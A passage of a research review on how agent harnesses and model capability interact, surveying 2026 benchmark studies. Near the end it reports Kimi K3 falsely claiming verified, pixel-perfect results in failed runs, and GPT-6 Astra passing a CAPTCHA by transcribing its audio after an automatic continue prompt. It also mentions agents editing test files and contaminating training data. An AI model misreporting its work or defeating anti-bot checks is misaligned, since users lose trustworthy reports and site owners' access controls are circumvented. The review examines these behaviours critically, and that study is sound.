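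Hu and colleagues suggest that a model must reach a threshold of capability before it can use a complex harness, and that a very capable model can solve many of the tasks without one. This fits the DeepSeek results, but it is an interpretation of five models from one family. The change in the Qwen family is also only ten tasks out of 300, which could be partly chance.

The pattern reversed on more open-ended work. In ProgramBench, an agent must write a whole program that behaves like an existing one. On a sample of its tasks, only the newest models consistently did better with OpenCode. On the full set, OpenCode raised Qwen3.7-Max's score from 42.9 to 51.7, whereas it had added less than three points to the model's score on SWE-bench Pro. Results on GitTaskBench, which covers varied tasks in code repositories, also favoured the stronger models.

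Hu and colleagues point out that fixing a reported bug follows a fairly standard routine, and that developers may have trained recent models on such tasks. If the harness starts to matter less on one benchmark, that may therefore mean only that the benchmark has become easy for the model.

*HarnessX* (2026), from the Darwin Agent Team, reports its largest gains for the weakest of three models. The system uses records of past runs to improve a harness automatically. On ALFWorld's simulated household tasks, it raised the success rate of Qwen3.5-9B, the weakest model, by 44.0 percentage points and that of Claude Sonnet 4.6 by 11.2. Qwen3.5-9B also gained the most on GAIA's research questions.

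This appears to conflict with the idea of a threshold, since Qwen3.5-9B is small. But HarnessX changes the harness in response to failures in recorded runs, whereas OpenCode is used as shipped. A small model may do well with a harness adapted to its failures and still struggle with a general-purpose one. The weakest model also had the most room to improve.

The performance of newer and stronger models still varies widely between harnesses. *Finding the Right Fit* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested five models in four harnesses: OpenHands, DeepSeek Harness, the minimal PI, and an agent built from the openJiuwen framework. The benchmarks covered general terminal use (TUA-Bench), professional work (ALE-CLI) and difficult command-line tasks (Terminal-Bench 4). The table gives the gap in points between each model's best and worst harness.

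| Model | TUA-Bench | ALE-CLI | Terminal-Bench 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 7 | 10 | 27 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 5 | 9 | 11 |
| GLM-5.3 | 9 | 6 | 11 |
| Kimi K3 | 14 | 16 | 17 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 11 | 10 | 6 |

Claude Opus 5, one of the two strongest models in the comparison, had the largest gap between harnesses. It solved 36 of the 63 Terminal-Bench tasks in OpenHands and 19 in PI, while GPT-6 Astra solved 31 in OpenHands and 38 in PI. DeepSeek never solved more than six tasks in any harness, so its small gap on the same benchmark doesn't indicate robustness. Each result counts one run per task, so chance contributes to all of these gaps, but it is unlikely to explain a gap of 17 tasks.

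### When more instructions make a model worse

*It's Not the Capability* (Cho, 2026) tested two assumptions that some developers make, that detailed instructions always make an agent more reliable and that stronger models need fewer of them. The study ran six models with three prompts on 24 small tasks, 432 runs in total. "Harness" in this study means only the prompt. The light prompt states the model's role and the task. The balanced prompt adds a four-step process and a list of files the model may change. The strict prompt sets out six stages, success criteria and instructions for checking the work.

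| Model | Light (of 24) | Balanced (of 24) | Strict (of 24) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 23 | 14 | 16 |
| Qwen3.5-122B, with extended reasoning | 21 | 18 | 22 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 23 | 23 | 21 |
| Gemma4:e2B | 22 | 22 | 22 |
| Qwen3.5:2B | 0 | 14 | 1 |
| LLaMA 3.2 | 4 | 1 | 5 |

Gemini 2.5 Flash, which Cho classifies as a frontier chat model, did much worse with the longer prompts. All 18 of its failures with those prompts were replies in the wrong format, and it still completed every task that involved editing or repairing a file. Cho suggests that the long instructions led the model to describe its work when the task called for only JSON.

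Cho also reports that strict instructions helped the frontier reasoning model, Qwen3.5-122B, but it gained only one task over the light prompt, which could easily be chance with one run per task. Gemini's loss of seven tasks is more convincing and is enough to show that extra instructions can harm a capable model.

Model size was a poor guide to how a model would respond to different prompts. Gemma4:e2B and Qwen3.5:2B each have about two billion parameters, but Gemma did equally well with all three prompts, while Qwen succeeded at more than one task only with the balanced prompt. These results don't extend to the rest of a harness, because each prompt already contained all the files and the models had no tools to call.

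### Can weak models use a sound harness?

Even when a harness supplies a correct skill, the model still has to load and follow it. In *Harness Updating Is Not Harness Benefit*, Lin, Wu and colleagues (2026) studied this in agents whose skills changed as they worked through a series of tasks. On one benchmark, the agents' prompts and memories changed too. Three models took turns writing the updates. For each of the six models that used the updates, the researchers recorded the largest of the three gains in success rate.

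The last two columns cover SkillsBench, a benchmark that tests skill use. A judge model decided whether each agent had followed the skills it loaded.

| Model | Gain on SWE-bench Verified | Gain on MCP-Atlas (tool use) | Gain on SkillsBench | Runs that loaded a skill | Of those, runs that followed it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 4.4 | 1.0 | 5.8 | 25% | 14% |
| Qwen3-235B | 19.3 | 4.3 | 1.1 | 96% | 35% |
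| GPT-OSS-120B | 15.8 | 7.0 | 7.0 | 45% | 44% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 2.4 | 3.6 | 15.1 | 79% | 60% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2.8 | 3.2 | 3.5 | 96% | 73% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 2.6 | 3.6 | 5.8 | 96% | 76% |

Lin and colleagues conclude that mid-strength models benefit most, strong ones somewhat less, and weak ones least. Their table only partly supports this. Qwen3-32B, the weakest model, had the smallest gain only on MCP-Atlas. On SWE-bench Verified, it gained more than any of the Claude models, with its success rate rising from 3.6% to 8.0%.

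The loading and following rates are better evidence that weak models fail to use good support. Multiplying the two rates shows that Qwen3-32B both loaded and followed a skill in under 4% of runs, compared with 34% for Qwen3-235B and 72% for Opus 4.6.

Two of Qwen3-32B's runs show how this happens. In the threejs task, the model identified the right skill but put the request to load it inside a larger action. The environment accepted such requests only as separate actions, so the model never received the skill's text. In the pg-essay-to-audiobook task, the model loaded the skill but treated its instructions as a finished script. When the first attempt failed, it stopped without trying the alternatives that the skill listed.

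The model is responsible for the second failure, since the instructions it needed were in its context. Responsibility for the first is less clear. A more careful model would have sent the request separately, but a harness could also have detected the request inside the larger action or returned an error explaining the correct form.

Weak models also follow a skill much less closely by the end of a run. Another judge scored how closely agents followed the skill's instructions, from 0 to 1. Qwen3-32B's score fell from 0.52 just after loading the skill to 0.13 at the end, while Opus 4.6's fell only from 0.89 to 0.80.

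A model that follows a skill in 4% of runs will rarely benefit from a good skill or be misled by a stale one. Opus 4.6 would be misled far more often unless it noticed that the instructions were out of date. Lin and colleagues didn't test stale skills, so the size of this effect is unknown.

Stronger models did not write clearly better updates. When Lin and colleagues varied the model that wrote them, the average gains on each benchmark differed by at most 3.1 points. On SkillsBench, updates by the small Qwen3.5-9B produced a gain of 3.8 points, compared with 2.3 for Opus 4.6. In one task about filtering a data stream, the two models wrote skills with the same sequence of steps, and either skill raised the agent's score from 0.67 to 1. Scores varied widely when Duan and colleagues tested models on repairing stale skills after a software release, so that task seems to depend more on the model.

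### Can strong models make up for a faulty harness?

Models can often repair a failure when the harness shows it to them. Li and colleagues examined ten pairs of Terminal-Bench runs, in which the same model attempted the same task in OpenHands and in PI. They found 192 signs of failure that the agent could have acted on, such as an error message or a failed test. In 180 of these cases, the model began the response without prompting from the harness.

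In 133 cases, agents responded by diagnosing the problem or making a targeted fix, which resolved it 116 times. Simple repetition was rare, occurring in 11 cases, seven of them in a single run. In successful runs, agents responded to failure signals with diagnosis or repair 81% of the time, compared with 56% in unsuccessful runs.

These figures are little help in assessing concealed errors, because they count only failures that produced a usable signal. They do show that models can make very good use of an accurate error message, so a harness that withholds one can perform much worse.

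PI's shell has no default time limit, so if a command never finishes, the model receives no feedback and never gets another turn. In 34 runs on Terminal-Bench and TUA-Bench, PI was still waiting for its last command to finish when the run ended.

Li and colleagues describe a task in which Kimi K3 had to move text within an image. In both PI and openJiuwen, the model started the image editor GIMP with a script that had no quit command, so GIMP waited indefinitely for more input.

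| | PI | openJiuwen |
|---|---|---|
| What happened to the command | It never returned | The harness stopped it after 300 seconds and reported a timeout |
| What the model did next | Nothing, because it received no further turn | It worked out that the script lacked a quit command, found the finished image and checked it |
| Result | Failure at the 40-minute limit | Success after 11 minutes |

The openJiuwen run was partly lucky, since GIMP had saved the image before it hung. But the PI run doesn't show whether Kimi could have recovered, because it never had the chance.

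A model can still compensate for a missing timeout by setting its own time limits. GPT-6 Astra did this for 56% to 67% of its shell commands in PI, where it also got its best Terminal-Bench and ALE-CLI scores. Setting time limits would not help with a wrapper that changes an error into "success".

Other harness rules can end a run before the model has corrected its mistake. OpenHands stops an agent that repeats the same failing action, which sensibly prevents endless loops. It ended 55 runs this way, including 48 in which Kimi K3 kept sending an edit command without the text to insert. In one of these, Kimi had designed its solution but written no code when OpenHands stopped it. Kimi completed the same task in both PI and openJiuwen. The bad edit commands are Kimi's mistake, but a simpler edit format might have prevented them. openJiuwen did prevent them by providing separate tools for writing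 and editing files.

### Defects that a stronger model does not remove

*Sage-Evolve-Preview* (2026) found that repairing the harness had similar benefits for two models of different strength, which suggests that stronger models don't outgrow harness defects. In its test, an agent tries to improve smaller language models by choosing their training data, training them and checking the results. The system looks for the agent's recurring mistakes and edits the harness to prevent them. It keeps an edit only if the edit corrects the targeted mistakes without spoiling many previously sound decisions.

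The researchers ran the agent with GLM-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.8, and labelled each failed round by its main defect before and after these edits. Five types of defect fell sharply under both models: misdiagnosing what the smaller model lacked, contaminating the training data with test material, repeating earlier experiments, skipping validation and stopping too early. Runaway generation, in which a model keeps producing text without finishing, fell only slightly. *Sage-Evolve-Preview* attributes this defect mainly to the model's text generation, which a harness edit can't easily change.

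The edited harness also improved the two models' results by similar amounts. On PostTrainBench, a set of seven such training tasks, it raised GLM-5.2's average from 30.3 to 37.2 and Opus 4.8's from 35.7 to 42.3. GLM with the edited harness did slightly better than Opus with the original one. These averages are for complete harnesses, so they don't show how much of the gain came from preventing early stopping.

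A weak model may have few defects that a harness can fix. In *One Recipe, Many Harnesses*, Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026) used one automatic method to improve harnesses for three models and eight programming languages. They looked for mistakes that a simple rule could prevent, such as submitting code that doesn't compile, editing a test file, or finishing without running the relevant test.

GPT-5-mini was the weakest of the three models in mini-SWE-agent, yet it made few of these mistakes. It failed mostly because it didn't find the faulty code or write a correct fix, and the improved harnesses helped it little in any language. Claude Haiku 4.5 improved in every language except Python. All three models made the fewest detectable mistakes in Python, and none of them improved there.

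Yang and colleagues conclude that models have different habits that a single measure of ability doesn't capture. They noticed these two patterns after seeing the results, and they improved each harness only once, so the explanation needs a separate test. GPT-5-mini also wrote its own harness edits, so it may have written poor ones. This is less likely because Lin and colleagues found only small differences between the models that wrote updates, although they didn't test GPT-5-mini.

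### When an old fix outlives the problem

Like a skill, a workaround in the harness can go stale, in this case because the model has changed.

Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to finish tasks prematurely as it approached its context limit, a behaviour some people call "context anxiety". Anthropic added context resets to the harness, which let the agent continue with a fresh context. The premature endings disappeared when the company used the same harness with Claude Opus 4.5, and it describes the resets as having become "dead weight".

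In this case, a newer model removed one cause of premature completion without any change to the harness. The code that had dealt with that cause then remained as an unnecessary complication. But Anthropic gives no figures, so the account doesn't establish how often Sonnet stopped early or whether the resets made Opus perform worse.

An unnecessary reset could do harm, because a fresh context may lack details that the agent needs later. Suppose resets prevent an early ending in 20% of runs with an old model and lose an essential detail in 2%. If each event decides whether its run succeeds, the resets raise the success rate by 18 points. With a new model that never stops early, the same resets lower it by 2 points. (These figures are illustrations.)

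Anthropic describes a similar change in how its agents ran commands. It first gave each agent a single container because earlier models couldn't manage several. As models improved, the single container became a limitation, because its failure could destroy the state of all the agent's work.

Hu and colleagues added context compression, a common form of support, to mini-SWE-agent and ran the full ProgramBench with two strong models. Qwen3.7-Max's score fell by 4.9 points and DeepSeek-V4-Pro's by 3.9, probably because the shortened history left out requirements and details of earlier work. Compression also cut the text sent to the models by 54% and 77%, so a developer might accept the lower scores to save money. The researchers didn't test older models, so these results don't show that compression used to help and then stopped.

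A better model may not need workarounds such as resets or a six-stage prompt, but it still can't learn from an error that the harness has discarded. A developer who switches models could therefore rerun a set of tasks with each workaround removed, while keeping error reporting and checks on the final result.

### Could a better model make a hidden fault more harmful?

A capable model might work around a fault and return a more convincing wrong result. The agent in the refund example ended with a one-line "done". A more capable one might look up the three orders, calculate the amounts and write a detailed summary for the accounts team. The refunds would still be missing, but the employee might be less likely to question the summary. (The second agent is an illustration.)

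This amplification argument depends on how often the model misses the fault and how often people accept the wrong result. Let *m* be the probability that the model misses a hidden fault and produces a wrong result, and *a* the probability that the user then accepts it. The probability of an accepted wrong result in a faulty run is *ma*. If a better model changes these values to *m*′ and *a*′, hidden faults become more harmful per run only when

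*m*′*a*′ > *ma*, or equivalently *a*′/*a* > *m*/*m*′.

Suppose the old model misses 60% of hidden faults and users accept half of the wrong results, so 30% of faulty runs end in an accepted error. If the new model misses only 30%, its results can't do more harm per run even if users accept every one. If it still misses 50%, the harm increases once users accept more than 60% of its wrong results. (These figures are illustrations.)

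The total number of failures can rise even if the rate per run falls, because people may give a better agent more work and check it less. For example, an agent that has half the error rate but handles three times as many refunds leaves more customers unpaid.

Evidence on whether better models miss fewer faults is mixed. More capable models did not consistently do better in either the tests with silent faults or the studies of false reports.

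Li and colleagues provide the closest evidence of persuasive wrong results. They read all 45 failed Terminal-Bench runs by Kimi K3 in openJiuwen. In 35 of these, the agent wrote a final report, and each time it claimed to have verified all the requirements. In three, the agent had noticed a discrepancy and blamed it on something outside its own work.

One task required a design for a simple game console whose video output exactly matched a reference image. Kimi's repairs greatly reduced the mismatch. It then compared frame 40 of its design's output with frame 60 of a model it had built itself, found no difference and reported a pixel-perfect match. The harness prompted it to check all the requirements again, and it spent seven more turns using the same faulty comparison. The grader found 123 of 61,440 pixels wrong.

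The agent had to do a lot of competent work to produce this convincing report of a wrong result. But the case doesn't test the amplification argument, because the harness had not concealed an error and Kimi was one of the two weakest models on that benchmark. The same model also completed the task correctly in DeepSeek Harness, by continuing to repair the design.

Another example shows how a crude harness rule can have more serious consequences with a capable model. GPT-6 Astra reached a CAPTCHA, a test meant to keep automated programs out of a website. In PI, DeepSeek Harness and openJiuwen, it stopped and asked the user to complete the test. The first two harnesses then ended the run, but openJiuwen twice sent an automatic instruction to continue. The agent then installed speech-recognition software, transcribed the audio version of the test and passed it.

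The benchmark counted this run as a success and counted the two runs that waited for a person as failures. The automatic message can help when an agent stops too soon, but the agent gets the same message when it appropriately asks for help. A model that didn't know how to solve the CAPTCHA would probably have remained stuck after receiving it.

None of these studies directly measures whether better models make hidden faults more harmful. A direct test would plant the same silent faults in one harness, run several models of increasing ability from the same family, and count the wrong results. People who didn't know which model wrote each report would then decide whether to accept it. This would estimate both *m* and *a*. The existing studies mostly measure how agents behave and leave out how users respond.
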